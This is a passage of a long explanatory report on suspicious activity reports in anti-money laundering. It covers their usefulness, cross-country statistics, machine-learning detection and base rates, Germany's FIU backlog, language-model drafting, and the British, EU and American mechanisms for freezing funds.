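| What share of reports do they find useful, if ten in each 100 help? | 34,000 of 4.6 million | 0.7% |
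| What share help to convict someone, if half of the cases succeed? | 17,000 of 4.6 million | 0.4% |
| How many successful cases are there for each report filed? | 1,700 to 4.6 million | 0.04% |

The last two rows describe the same 1,700 successful cases. They differ by a factor of ten because one counts every report that helped and the other counts only one report per case. Critics who divide convictions by reports make the second calculation.

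The FBI's actual figures show the same pattern. Its complex financial crime programme linked nearly four in ten active investigations to a filing in fiscal 2025. According to FinCEN, 14,167 SARs named 5,257 of the programme's subjects, nearly three per subject. Those SARs were 0.3 percent of the year's total. Adding the FBI's programmes for terrorism, drugs, corruption and transnational organised crime raises the count to 20,132, or 0.4 percent, if no report appears under two programmes.

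These figures undercount the reports that were used, because they leave out every other agency and any report from an earlier year. They can also overcount, because a report can name a suspect without helping the investigation.

Big cases widen the gap between the two fractions, because one investigation may involve hundreds of reports. In the successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's latest awards, investigators reviewed 16,172 Bank Secrecy Act reports, including cash reports, from 1,414 institutions. Those cases led to 96 convictions, or one for about every 168 reports. As with the drug couriers in western Washington, a high ratio of reports to convictions does not mean that most of the reports were useless.

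### What happens when filings double

The share of reports that investigators use depends partly on how many investigators there are. Suppose firms in the invented example file 9.2 million reports instead of 4.6 million, but police still have the staff for only 4,000 investigations. If those investigations still use 34,000 reports, the share falls from 0.7 percent to under 0.4 percent, even if the additional reports are excellent.

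The IRS may be in this position. Its criminal investigators told GAO that 13 percent of their investigations in fiscal 2020 and 2021 began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing. By fiscal 2025 the figure was 11.7 percent, although firms were filing far more SARs. The share may have fallen because the reports became less useful for finding new suspects, which would fit Takáts's theory, or because the agency had too few agents to open more cases.

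Old reports complicate the calculation too. An investigator in 2025 might use a report from 2020, when firms filed 2.4 million by GAO's figures. If all 34,000 reports in the example came from 2020, investigators would be using 1.4 percent of that year's reports rather than 0.7 percent. So when filings are growing, dividing this year's uses by this year's filings understates the share of reports that will eventually be used. The size of the error depends on how old reports typically are when investigators use them, which agencies did not track when GAO asked.

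A low share also doesn't show that banks could safely stop filing the rest. That depends on whether anyone can identify the useful reports in advance. If firms dropped half of their reports at random, an investigation that would have drawn on ten reports would lose all ten only about once in a thousand times. But an investigation that depended on one report, like the one that led the Arizona detective to Joan Pike's recruiters, would lose it half the time. The overall percentage counts every report equally, even though reports about large networks are partly replaceable and a single report about an unknown person may not be.

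### Why nobody follows each report to the end

Tracing what happened to Pike's report would mean following it through the separate records of the bank, FinCEN, the detective, a prosecutor's office and perhaps a court. The detective would have to note that the report supplied the wallet address, and the prosecutor would have to copy that note into another system. The court file would not mention the confidential report. If the recruiters went to prison four years later, somebody would have to look back and decide how much the report had contributed.

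FinCEN tried to assemble this information for a study of the reports' value, completed in 2020, by asking agencies for data on how the reports had affected their cases. According to GAO, agencies collected the data inconsistently or not at all. The study concluded that FinCEN would need standardised records from each agency. In 2022, FinCEN officials could not say when they would release the study.

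Some of the obstacles are legal. The reports are confidential, and American law also generally bars officers assisting a prosecution from disclosing what happens before a grand jury. Justice Department officials said this second rule limits what agencies can record, including whether they used a report before a grand jury. GAO was less convinced that the confidentiality of reports prevents agencies from producing any statistics, because the restrictions on disclosing reports protect individual reports and not totals.

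Better organisation could have removed other obstacles. The Justice Department asked its money laundering section to produce the statistics that Congress had ordered, but the section had no experience with statistical reports. When the section emailed the IRS, the person responsible for replying had left. Secret Service officials said they knew of no request.

GAO has since closed both of its recommendations, after the department surveyed its agencies about what they could record and brought in its chief statistician. The department's second annual report, for fiscal 2022, included additional statistics. But in February 2024 GAO was still urging the government to develop a consistent way to track the results of its work against illicit finance.

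Officials use easier measures instead. FinCEN advertises "Effectiveness +90%", but the Cato Institute (2026) points out that this is the share of surveyed users who value the data. According to Court, the bank examiners who decide whether a firm has reported properly are not permitted to know how the reports are ultimately used, so they can check whether a bank filed on time and documented its decisions, but not whether its reports helped anyone.

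An agency could estimate the share of reports that lead to action from a random sample, which would cost less than following every report. It could choose 2,000 reports from a single year and check after one, three and six years whether anyone had opened them, requested documents or used them in a case. If the true share were 4 percent, the estimate would normally be within about one percentage point. The Law Commission's staff read 663 British reports to judge their quality, so a project on this scale is realistic. It would miss some uses that investigators failed to record, and it would not show whether police would have found the same information elsewhere. But it would count all the reports in the same way, unlike the 4 percent and 10 percent figures.

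### Which comparisons between countries hold up

The safest comparison is between one country's figures in different years, provided the definitions stay the same. The number of American reports grew by about 12 percent from fiscal 2022 to 2025, while the number of British reports fell by about 4 percent between 2021–22 and 2024–25. These figures suggest that the two countries' trends differ and that rapid growth is not inevitable.

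Comparisons between countries need to adjust for population. In 2020 the United States received almost twice as many reports as Australia, Canada and Britain combined, but it had the lowest rate per person of the four. It received around seven reports for every 1,000 people, against nine in Britain and ten each in Australia and Canada. By 2025 the American rate had risen to between 12 and 14, depending on which total is used, and the British rate was about 12.5. These rates can show that one country's banks don't report vastly more than another's, but not which country reports too much, because the amount of crime and the number of payments also differ.

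Comparing the shares of reports that authorities pursue is much riskier. Italy's FIU dismissed only 4 percent of the laundering reports it analysed in 2011, but the other 96 percent did not necessarily lead to action, because a report that an FIU doesn't dismiss may still sit unread in a police office. That 96 percent reflects analysts' decisions, whereas Europol's 10 percent refers to investigations and the 4 percent in the American survey refers to phone calls. Dutch "suspicious" transactions aren't comparable with these figures either, because FIU-Nederland has already filtered them.

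GAO's figures for 2019–20 imply about 8,800 reports for each FinCEN employee, compared with about 1,100 in Canada and 650 in Australia. FinCEN could not read everything it receives at that ratio, but this doesn't show that American reports get less attention overall, since hundreds of other agencies search the database themselves, and the Australian and Canadian units also use staff to inspect firms. The evidence that volume can do harm is better in Britain, where UKFIU officials told GAO that they had moved staff from advising firms to processing reports, and that the quality of the reports then declined.

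The Financial Action Task Force's international evaluations avoid some of these problems by assessing countries against common criteria. Many countries do fairly well at producing and using financial intelligence but score consistently lower on investigating laundering and confiscating assets, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *Bridging intelligence and investigations*. The institute blames poor cooperation between agencies and intelligence that doesn't match what investigators need. It was promoting a training course on that problem, and the scores are based on evaluators' judgement, not a count of reports. Still, the pattern suggests that many leads stall after they leave the FIU. Where this happens, better reports from banks might hardly change the share that ends in a seizure or conviction.

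## Whether better software can find the useful reports

If software could predict which reports would be useful, banks could stop writing many of the others and FIUs could read the best ones first. Banks and some FIUs already use software to choose what people review. Much of it follows fixed rules, but some now uses machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases. Machine-learning programs often look very accurate in research papers, but their accuracy in a bank depends mainly on how rare criminals are among its customers and whether anyone knows which past customers were criminals.

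### From rules to scores

A monitoring rule compares a payment with a fixed limit. *Towards Artificial Intelligence Enabled Financial Crime Detection* (2021) gives typical examples: flagging a cash transaction above 10,000, a payment above 10,000 to a country on a list, or a private customer's payment that is above 10,000 and more than 1.5 times last month's average. None of these rules would have flagged Joan Pike's $8,300. Her bank noticed her through a different rule, based on how quickly the money left.

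Rules are easy to explain to an examiner, but each one checks only a fact or two. Lower limits overwhelm a bank's analysts with false alerts, while higher limits let careful criminals stay below them. *BlazingAML* (2026) says the spread of mobile payments has made this worse.

A learned model combines many weak signs into one score. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that finds money mules at OCBC, the Singapore bank where they work. It uses 280 figures for each customer, many of them calculated over periods from 7 to 180 days. The figures include how many people paid the customer, how closely outgoing money matches incoming money, and whether the customer's contacts have appeared in earlier reports.

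The model then builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts customers with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether this week's income is far above the usual level, and each new tree is built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Together the trees produce a score, which the bank adjusts so that about eight in ten customers who score 0.8 should be mules. Analysts review customers who score 0.8 or higher. Pike's eleven years with her bank would probably lower her score, while nine new senders in four days would raise it.

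Other models examine whole networks, treating accounts as points and payments as lines between them. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes models that look for patterns launderers tend to produce, such as many accounts paying into one that then pays many others, or money that travels in a circle. A bank sees only part of the network, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues relied on figures about individual customers.

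*Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) also proposes that a bank keep its rules and add a learned model after them as a second filter. The model can run in batches, since banks often have weeks to file a report. The paper warns that a bank that automates too much and drops the human check is more likely to be fined.

### One criminal in ten thousand

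Suppose a bank has 10 million customers, of whom 1,000 are criminals. A test flags 90 percent of the criminals and 1 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 criminals and 99,990 innocent customers. Its precision, the share of flagged customers who are criminals, is 900 in 100,890, or about 0.9 percent.

The test is wrong about 99 times out of 100 when it flags someone, because the bank has 9,999 innocent customers for every criminal. If *b* is the base rate (the share of all accounts that are criminal), *r* the share of criminals the test catches and *f* the share of innocent customers it flags, then:

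precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table shows what happens when the test improves. The last column assumes a team that can investigate 100 cases a week, roughly what OCBC's three analysts manage.

| Criminals caught | Innocent customers flagged | True flags | False flags | Precision | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 19 years |
| 99% | 1% | 990 | 99,990 | 1.0% | 19 years |
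| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% | 2 years |
| 90% | 0.01% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% | 19 weeks |

Catching nearly every criminal barely changes the share of flagged customers who are criminals. Cutting the false-flag rate to a tenth raises that share about ninefold, but about eleven in twelve flagged customers are still innocent.

Early learned models performed much worse than this. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) cites two tests on real data from 2010 and 2011. One system caught 52 percent of cases while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest, and the other caught 64 percent while wrongly flagging 6 percent. At the second system's rates, the bank in the example would flag about 600,000 innocent customers to find 640 criminals.

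The term "false positive" is also ambiguous, since a false-positive rate can mean the share of alerts that are false or the share of innocent customers flagged. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering* cites a learned system with false positives below 3 percent, compared with more than 95 percent for rules. The figure for rules is probably the share of alerts that are false. If the 3 percent is the share of innocent customers flagged, the two figures can't be compared. In the example, flagging 3 percent of innocent customers would produce about 300,000 false alerts, and more than 99 percent of all alerts would be false.

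### A test on a real bank's customers

OCBC's model did much better than the older ones. Zhang and colleagues trained it on customers from 2025 and tested it on four weeks in December of that year. It caught about 82 percent of the known mules, and 91 percent of the customers it flagged were mules. The bank then used the model for a month on live alerts, with these results:

| | Old rules | Learned model |
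|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | 211 | 302 |
| Share that analysts confirmed as mules | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules per month (calculated) | 129 | 269 |
| False alerts per month (calculated) | 82 | 33 |

The analysts therefore found about twice as many mules and spent less than half as much time on innocent customers. The totals are approximate because the paper also gives a figure of 400 reviewed cases in four weeks.

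The model scored between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, and about 11 of every 100 it passed to the analysts were false alerts. That is a false-flag rate of about one in every 2,000 cases scored. The result shows that a bank can get the rate low enough to deal with the base-rate problem, at least for this kind of crime.

Other banks may not get the same results. OCBC's old rules were already right 61 percent of the time, whereas only about one in 25 alerts at large American banks led to a report in 2017, so mules may be unusually easy to find at OCBC. The model's inputs include how many police orders the bank has received about a customer, so some of the people it flagged were already known to the police. The analysts who confirmed the alerts had also read the model's explanation of why the customer looked suspicious. The 82 percent covers only mules among customers the bank had reviewed,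 so nobody knows how many others the model missed.

Banks rarely release customer data, so most researchers can't run such a test and use simulated payments instead. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), for instance, uses an IBM dataset of 5,078,345 transfers, of which 5,177 are laundering. Every transfer is labeled correctly because the simulator created the laundering, whereas no real bank can be sure that all its own records are labeled correctly. A model may also learn patterns that are specific to the simulator and that real launderers don't follow.

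Laundering is also fairly common in the simulated IBM data, at about one transfer in 1,000, compared with one account in 10,000 in the earlier example. The same test, which catches 90 percent of criminals and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, would have a precision of 8.4 percent on the IBM data instead of 0.9 percent. A bank that bought the software because of the 8.4 percent figure would find it much less precise than expected.

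Some researchers try to make the tests more realistic. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) uses SynthAML, which contains more than 16 million invented transactions and 20,000 alerts based on statistical patterns in confidential data from the bank Spar Nord. *TRACK* (2026) tests a detection method on three simulated datasets, real Bitcoin payments and a private network of payments between banks to see whether the results carry over. A method that does well on all of these deserves more trust than one with a higher score on a single simulation.

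### Learning from the bank's own suspicions

A machine learning model needs past cases labeled with the right answers, but banks rarely find out what happened after they filed a report, as *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) points out. Researchers often use the bank's own decisions as the labels instead, counting the customers it reported as criminals and everyone else as innocent. The model then learns to imitate the bank's investigators, including any defensive filing.

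Some people accept a model that predicts what an investigator would find suspicious, because the law requires banks to report suspicions and leaves others to establish crimes. Such a model can help a bank obey the law, but it is much less useful to a detective deciding which of 4.8 million reports to read.

Sometimes even the bank's decision is missing. *Towards Artificial Intelligence Enabled Financial Crime Detection* uses data that a bank's experts had only partly labelled, and the researchers generated the remaining labels automatically. If simple rules supply the labels, the model will mostly learn to reproduce those rules.

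Labels can also reflect prejudice. A model trained on many reports like the one on the British property buyer in the Law Commission's audit would learn to treat unfamiliar countries as suspicious. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) notes that banks commonly associate a new account held by a foreign customer with higher risk. A model can't learn from reports alone whether such customers launder more money or merely attract more suspicion.

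OCBC had better labels than most banks, because many came from police orders to seize money and the others from analysts' investigations. But only 496 of its 2,176 labelled records were for customers analysts had cleared. Zhang and colleagues added unlabelled customers and treated them as innocent, until the data contained five non-mules for every mule. Some of the added customers may have been mules nobody had caught.

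A bank could instead investigate a random sample of customers, but at a base rate of one criminal in 10,000 customers, it would have to examine about 10,000 to find one. *Machine learning methods to detect money laundering in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2020) found that programs that used no labels and looked only for unusual payments could not pick out the illicit ones, because these resembled ordinary transactions. The paper therefore also covers methods that need people to label only a few cases.

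Court results would not reliably show which reports were useful either. German prosecutors sent the country's FIU 41,743 notices of case outcomes in 2025, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*. Only 1,669, or 4 percent, concerned indictments, judgments or similar decisions, and prosecutors had dropped nearly all the other cases. The FIU says that its information often helps investigate the underlying crime even when prosecutors drop the laundering case. If police decided that Joan Pike was a victim and never charged her, training data based on convictions would label her account innocent, although stolen money had passed through it.

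### How 290,000 German reports got stuck

FIUs use software to rank the reports they receive, and Germany's experience shows how this can go wrong. In 2017 the government moved the FIU from the Federal Criminal Police Office, where it had 34 staff, to the customs service. More than 30,000 reports piled up, and the FIU did not clear them until July 2018, according to the federal government. The National's *Struggling anti-money laundering unit sends panic through Germany* quotes Sebastian Fiedler, a senior detective, calling the situation the "biggest security disaster in post-war history".

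From January 2020 the FIU ranked reports by risk instead of analysing them all in depth. The finance ministry described this procedure to parliament in *100.000 unbearbeitete Geldwäsche-Verdachtsmeldungen bei der Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) und FATF-Deutschlandprüfung* (2023). When a report arrives, a computer searches police and customs databases for matches, which an analyst then examines. Until late 2022, analysts also gave each promising report a risk profile, which determined its place in the queue. The remaining reports stayed in an "information pool", where the system kept comparing them with new information. The FIU had to delete them after three years if it had not passed them on.

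The ranking relied on a keyword search for certain priority risks, according to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). *Unbeantwortete und weitere offene Fragen zu Missständen bei der Financial Intelligence Unit*, a German government reply to the opposition, shows that only 14.7 percent of new reports matched one of the priorities in 2021 and that the number of reports rose from 144,005 in 2020 to 337,186 in 2022.

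In February 2022 the FIU's head, Christof Schulte, told a parliamentary committee that there was no backlog. But by that September, 100,963 reports that the FIU had marked as relevant were waiting, and investigators later found another 188,860 whose status was unclear. Schulte then said he had meant only faxed reports that nobody had entered into the system.

The FIU and its consultants at PwC blamed the backlog mainly on poor management, according to the Bundesregierung's *Missstände bei der Financial Intelligence Unit*. The FIU's leaders had let the heads of its units hand reports to analysts whenever somebody was free, and nobody counted the reports still waiting. The large number of incoming reports, inefficient filters and faulty software made the backlog worse. The government accepted these explanations but thought the FIU could have acted earlier if it had known how large the backlog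 was.

Most of the backlog grew while the FIU was using FIU-Analytics, a machine-learning program it had been running since the end of 2020. A court described the program as helping with the initial comparison against databases, before the ranking. The government would not tell parliament how the program worked, saying criminals might learn to evade it, so outsiders can't judge whether it helped. Bad data would probably have limited any program, because firms often filled the compulsory fields with unusable information.

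The FIU borrowed 236 customs officials to clear the backlog and trained them for two and a half to four and a half days. It selected 58,288 of the 289,823 reports for closer analysis, and by the end of May 2023 it had sent 27,091 to law enforcement. Of these, 10,200 concerned money laundering and 16,891 concerned other crimes. None concerned terrorist financing.

About nine in ten of the waiting reports therefore contained nothing the FIU thought worth passing on, which supports the view that many reports are of little use. But the rest pointed to thousands of possible crimes, and some of those reports had waited more than two years. The keyword search was also a poor guide to which reports were useful. Opposition members, citing the FATF, said about 86 percent of the reports the FIU sent to law enforcement in 2020 had no link to its priority risks. Those priorities covered laundering and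 terrorist financing, while most of the useful reports concerned other offences.

Police behaviour also suggests that the backlog mattered. After some forces gained direct access to the FIU's data in August 2022, 1,120 of the 1,135 reports they opened in the first months were in the backlog, though the FIU may already have sent them many of the other reports they wanted.

### Sorting what banks have already filtered

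Ranking reports should be easier for software than finding criminals among all of a bank's customers, because the bank has already removed nearly all the innocent customers. Suppose an FIU receives 100,000 reports and 9,000 are worth passing on, about the same share as in the German backlog. A test that catches 90 percent of the useful reports and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would have a precision of 90 percent, a hundred times its precision on bank accounts.

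No test is likely to be that accurate, because everyone named in a report already looks suspicious. But a test that caught 90 percent of the useful reports and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the useless ones would still cut the number the FIU had to read from 100,000 to about 26,000. The 900 useful reports it missed would stay in the database, where a detective could find them if the FIU allowed police to search it.

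Germany has chosen to rely more on this kind of sorting. A motion in the Bundestag (2023) stated that the FIU may decide not to analyse a report beyond an automatic comparison of data. According to its 2024 annual report, the FIU then agreed with its partner authorities on criteria for an automated filter, and the criteria were evaluated in May 2024.

The number of analyses the FIU sends out more than doubled to about 82,000 in 2023, according to the legal publisher R&W (2025), and reached 87,731 in 2024. In 2025 it dropped by 24 percent to 67,024, although the number of incoming reports grew by 41 percent. The FIU says it now concentrates on riskier and more complicated cases, but PayTechLaw found no solid data in the annual report on how far the analyses contribute to successful prosecutions.

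The evidence from individual cases is mixed. In a project called Barrakuda, the FIU's analysts used 110 reports about a call-centre fraud to identify 35 more people and ten shell companies. But a credit card fraud that cost its victims more than €300 million continued for years despite several hundred reports.

### Letting language models write the reports

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can draft the written explanation that takes up much of an investigator's time. In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which AI agents draft whole reports and another agent checks the text. They claim it is faster and more accurate than traditional methods, but they are assessing their own system. They also warn that language models sometimes invent facts.

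At OCBC, a language model explains to analysts why a customer has a high score. Zhang and colleagues tried three models on 20 confirmed cases and asked independent evaluators, who did not know which model wrote each explanation, to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. The best model scored 4.20 for factual accuracy and the worst 2.55. The models often exaggerated how much a fact had contributed to the customer's score, occasionally by a factor of ten. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

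A better language model would not prevent every error. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a system that drafted the sentence "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)" for a suspicious activity report. The system had based its alert on an overall indicator, but its template was written for alerts based on specific payments. Its developers changed the software to say when no particular payment was involved. Such mistakes are hard to correct later because the customer never sees the report. If a draft wrongly said that Pike had recruited other mules, a detective might believe it fourteen months later.

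Language models can also help decide which alerts deserve attention. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* tests a system that must find evidence for its verdict and is then run on altered versions of the same case. If the researchers remove the laundering pattern and the model still gives it as a reason for suspicion, its explanation is wrong. This check is a useful safeguard, although the tests use synthetic data.

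Cheaper drafting could also lead to more weak reports, as Takáts warned. If a language model cut the cost of filling in a form from the earlier $120 to $12, the bank's cutoff for filing would fall from about one chance in 4,200 to one in 42,000.

But software that investigates customers better would make innocent people look less suspicious. In the earlier furniture example, the analyst saw one chance in 500 that the sale was a cover story. If a program quickly found the advertisement for the sofa and matched the buyers' names to the payments, the chance might fall to one in 100,000, and the bank could close the case even with the lower cutoff. So a bank will probably file more weak reports if it buys software only to write them, but it may not if it also uses the software to check customers' explanations.

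More reports are not always a bad sign. OCBC's new model raised the number of alerts by 43 percent, and a larger share of them proved correct. Germany's digital banks filed 29 percent of the country's reports in 2025, up from 13 percent a year earlier. The FIU attributes their large share to online sign-up, heavy payment traffic, customers who use cryptocurrency and greater exposure to fraud. These figures don't show how many of the reports were drafted by software. If the form had a box to mark such reports, an FIU could check whether police use them as often as the ones people write.

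## Whether a report stops money in time

Joan Pike forwarded each payment to the cryptocurrency exchange within hours, so the money had left her bank before anyone there opened the alert. Better software might have led an analyst to her account sooner. But in the United States, even a prompt and accurate suspicious activity report does not stop a payment unless the bank chooses to hold it or is legally ordered to.

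### The thirty-day clock

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an American bank must file a report within 30 calendar days after it first detects facts that may justify one. If it has not identified a suspect by the day of detection, it may take up to 30 more days to look for one. If the crime needs immediate attention, such as an ongoing laundering scheme, the bank must also telephone a law enforcement agency at once. The rule does not require the bank to hold the money in the meantime.

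The 30 days also start later than the wording suggests. They begin when the bank concludes that it knows or has reason to suspect something reportable, not when its software raises an alert, according to official guidance in BankersOnline's *Date of “Initial Detection” and the 30-Day SAR Clock*. The review before that point may reasonably take a long time.

If Pike's payments arrived between 3 and 6 March, the alert appeared on the 6th, and the investigator concluded on the 27th that the activity was suspicious, the bank would have until 26 April to file, 54 days after the first payment. Real gaps can be much longer. In a set of leaked American reports that journalists revealed in 2020, the median time between a transaction and the report on it was 166 days, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

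| Stage | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| Pike forwards the money | Hours, in the invented case |
| An American bank reviews an alert | No fixed limit |
| The bank files, once it has concluded that the activity is suspicious | Up to 30 days, or 60 without a suspect |
| Transaction to report, in the leaked American reports | 166 days at the median |
| Most ordinary British reports become visible to police | 7 to 10 days |
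| The UKFIU decides on a consent request | 2.8 days on average, 7 working days at most |
| Money stays blocked after a refusal | 31 days, plus up to 186 with a court's permission |
| A British account freezing order | Up to two years |

A report that comes too late to stop one payment may still help stop later ones. If a scheme moves money at a steady rate for *T* days and the authorities step in after *D* days, they can stop at most (*T* − *D*)/*T* of the money. With a delay of 166 days, they can stop at most a little over half the money in a scheme that lasts a year, and none in one that lasts five months. Ordinary reports are therefore more useful against a drug organisation that deposits cash every week than against a fraud completed in an afternoon.

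### How a British consent request blocks money

Britain's consent request is the main exception among the systems described so far, because the bank asks before it moves the money. The procedure has up to five steps:

1. The bank holds the payment and sends its request to the UKFIU.
2. The UKFIU has seven working days to reply. If the bank hears nothing in that time, it may go ahead.
3. If the UKFIU refuses, a further period of 31 days begins, which the law calls a moratorium. The money stays put during this time, although no judge has considered the case.
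4. Investigators who need longer can ask a court. Under a 2017 change to the law, it can extend the moratorium by up to 31 days at a time, for no more than 186 extra days.
5. Investigators obtain an order that freezes or restrains the money, or the moratorium ends and the bank may release it.

The UKFIU usually answers well before the deadline. Its average response time fell from 3.11 days in 2023–24 to 2.8 days a year later, according to AAT Comment's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) annual report* (2026). But if a case goes through every stage, a customer can lose access to the money for more than seven months before any freezing order.

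In the year to March 2024, the UKFIU received 57,081 requests and refused 2,881 of them, or 5 percent, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024*. The year before, it had refused 1,995 out of 74,431. The agency thinks requests fell partly because Parliament had raised from £250 to £1,000 the sum below which banks need no consent to operate an account. Refusals rose by 44 percent even though there were 17,000 fewer requests, so most of the requests that were no longer made would probably have been of little use to police. Britain also had more investigators, because a levy introduced in April 2023 paid for nearly 400 extra staff across law enforcement, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*.

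Authorities took action against the money in 1,797 of the refused cases, about 62 percent, compared with 83 percent the year before. The UKFIU reversed 906 refusals, up from 72. The National Crime Agency explains that police were making more use of the 31 days to investigate. Refusals had therefore become partly a way to give police more time, and hundreds of customers waited for money that the authorities decided not to take.

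The requests also brought police new cases. In 1,804 of the refusals, the UKFIU knew of no earlier investigation, and 976 of these cases led to orders that denied suspects £121.1 million. This is better evidence than most database searches provide, because each order follows from a particular request. Authorities still denied suspects £32.2 million in cases where the UKFIU knew of no earlier investigation and gave permission to move the money.

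In 2024–25 the total reached a record £382.6 million, through 2,048 orders. The Insolvency Practitioners Association reports a 59 percent increase from £240.1 million. Clifford Chance's figure of £183.5 million covers only refused requests, so comparing it with the record would wrongly suggest that the total had doubled. A single request accounted for more than £103 million of the record, according to The Paypers. Without it, the total would have risen by about 16 percent, almost the same as the rise in the number of orders.

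Of the 1,797 refused requests that led to action in 2023–24, 1,743 involved less than £500,000 each and averaged about £52,000. The other 54 accounted for half of the total amount. Few cases need a court extension, but applications for one doubled to 151 in 2024–25.

A consent request can only work if the firm becomes suspicious before the money leaves. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* give figures by sector for 2024–25, and the differences are large:

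| Type of firm | Reports | Consent requests | Requests as a share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitors | 2,189 | 1,286 | 59% |
| Banks with a full licence | 508,817 | 26,118 | 5% |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | 14,153 | 107 | 0.8% |

A solicitor may hold a buyer's money for weeks before a house purchase goes through, which leaves plenty of time to ask, while customers of a cryptocurrency exchange can often withdraw their money within minutes. This difference probably explains part of the gap, and it makes the procedure weakest at the kind of firm Pike sent the money to.

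The other 14 in 15 British reports do not pause any transaction while the UKFIU considers them. Its staff read and sorted 60,671 reports in 2023–24, about 7 percent of the year's total, to find potentially important intelligence.

### Suspension in the European Union

Under the EU's 2015 directive, a firm that knows or suspects a transaction is linked to criminal money must hold it back until the firm has reported it and followed any instructions from the FIU. If holding it back is impossible, or would make it harder to pursue the people behind it, the firm may complete the transaction first and report it immediately afterwards. Each FIU must also have the power to suspend a suspicious transaction, directly or through another authority, while it analyses the case.

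National laws differ on how long a reported payment can be held. A German bank may normally make the payment if it hears nothing by the end of the third working day after its report, but the German FIU can stop a transaction for up to a month. The French FIU can do so for up to ten working days and the Italian FIU for up to five. A longer suspension gives analysts more time to find a victim or go to court, but it may also cause an innocent business to miss its payroll.

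The EU's new rules will bring these systems closer together from July 2027. A firm will be able to proceed with a reported transaction if it hears nothing from the FIU for three working days. FIUs will generally be able to suspend a transaction for up to ten working days and the use of an account for up to five. The power to suspend an account matters most for someone like Pike, who received nine payments in four days, because blocking one payment would not have stopped the next.

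In both Britain and the EU, a bank that reports a suspicious payment and gets no reply may go ahead with it, whether officials judged the payment harmless or never reviewed it. Delays at a financial intelligence unit (FIU) can therefore let suspect money through as well as leave reports unread.

### Fast channels for fraud victims

The fastest official channels in the United States usually start with a fraud victim's complaint. The victim asks their bank to recall the payment and files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, if the case meets the criteria, the center's Recovery Asset Team sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account. If the money has already moved on and the team learns where, it can ask the next bank to freeze the account there.

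Starting with a victim's complaint skips the slowest part of an ordinary report, because the victim already knows that a crime has taken place and the complaint names the account that received the money.

For payments abroad, the FBI works with FinCEN's Rapid Response Program. FinCEN passes the information to the FIU in the receiving country and encourages the authorities there to use their own powers. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) and FinCEN give these results:

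| Channel | Amount reported | Amount frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, domestic payments, 2025 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| FBI, international payments, 2025 | $331 million (calculated) | $172 million | 52% |
| FinCEN, fiscal 2025 | $363 million | $182 million | 50% |

The last two rows overlap, so adding them would count some money twice.

Frozen money does not always get back to the victim. FinCEN's partners returned $95.5 million in fiscal 2025, or about 26 cents for every dollar reported to the program. Some of the rest may be returned later, but the record since 2015 is only slightly better. In that time the program has helped freeze more than $1.76 billion, and victims have received $991 million of it. The more than $1.8 billion that FinCEN says it has "interdicted" includes money that was stopped but has not been returned to victims.

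The high success rates also come from a small, favourable selection of cases. The FBI team handled 3,900 incidents in 2025, worth almost $300,000 each on average, while the center received more than a million complaints. Americans lost about $21 billion to cybercrime that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* (2026). The $679 million the team froze was about 3 percent of those losses.

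One of the team's successes began in March 2025, when an elderly buyer in Missouri received wire instructions that appeared to come from a title company, which handles the legal side of an American house purchase. The buyer sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudster's account. The team contacted the bank immediately after the complaint, confirmed that the bank had frozen the money, and learned that other victims had paid into the same account. The circumstances were favourable because the victim had sent one large payment, which was still in the first account.

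Criminals can make money much harder to stop in time by splitting it up. The FBI warns that criminals who take over a victim's account may send 50 or more payments to different banks at the same time. A September 2026 review by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found that fraudsters there usually cash out after the money has passed through two or three mule accounts, in smaller and smaller amounts (summarised in Clare and Clifford, 2026, *POCA Advisory Issue 3*).

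Victims must also realise quickly that someone has cheated them. A company that pays a false invoice may find out when the real supplier asks to be paid. The widower in Arizona believed he was in a romance, so for months he had no reason to call anyone. If one of the people who paid Pike had complained the same afternoon, the team might have reached her bank, or the exchange, in time.

### Reported, but still a customer

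A bank that reports a customer can usually go on serving them. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News, ICIJ and their partners published the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports. Nearly 90 financial institutions had filed the reports, flagging over $2 trillion in transactions between 1999 and 2017. BuzzFeed News concluded that Western banks could have blocked almost any of these payments, but mostly let them through and kept collecting fees.

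ThinkAdvisor's *The World Is Losing the Money Laundering Fight* (2020) gives two examples from the investigation. JPMorgan Chase allegedly processed payments for Paul Manafort after he resigned as Donald Trump's campaign manager amid money-laundering allegations. HSBC kept moving money for an investment fund already under investigation as a suspected Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. ICIJ also found that five global banks moved illicit money even after American authorities fined them for earlier failures.

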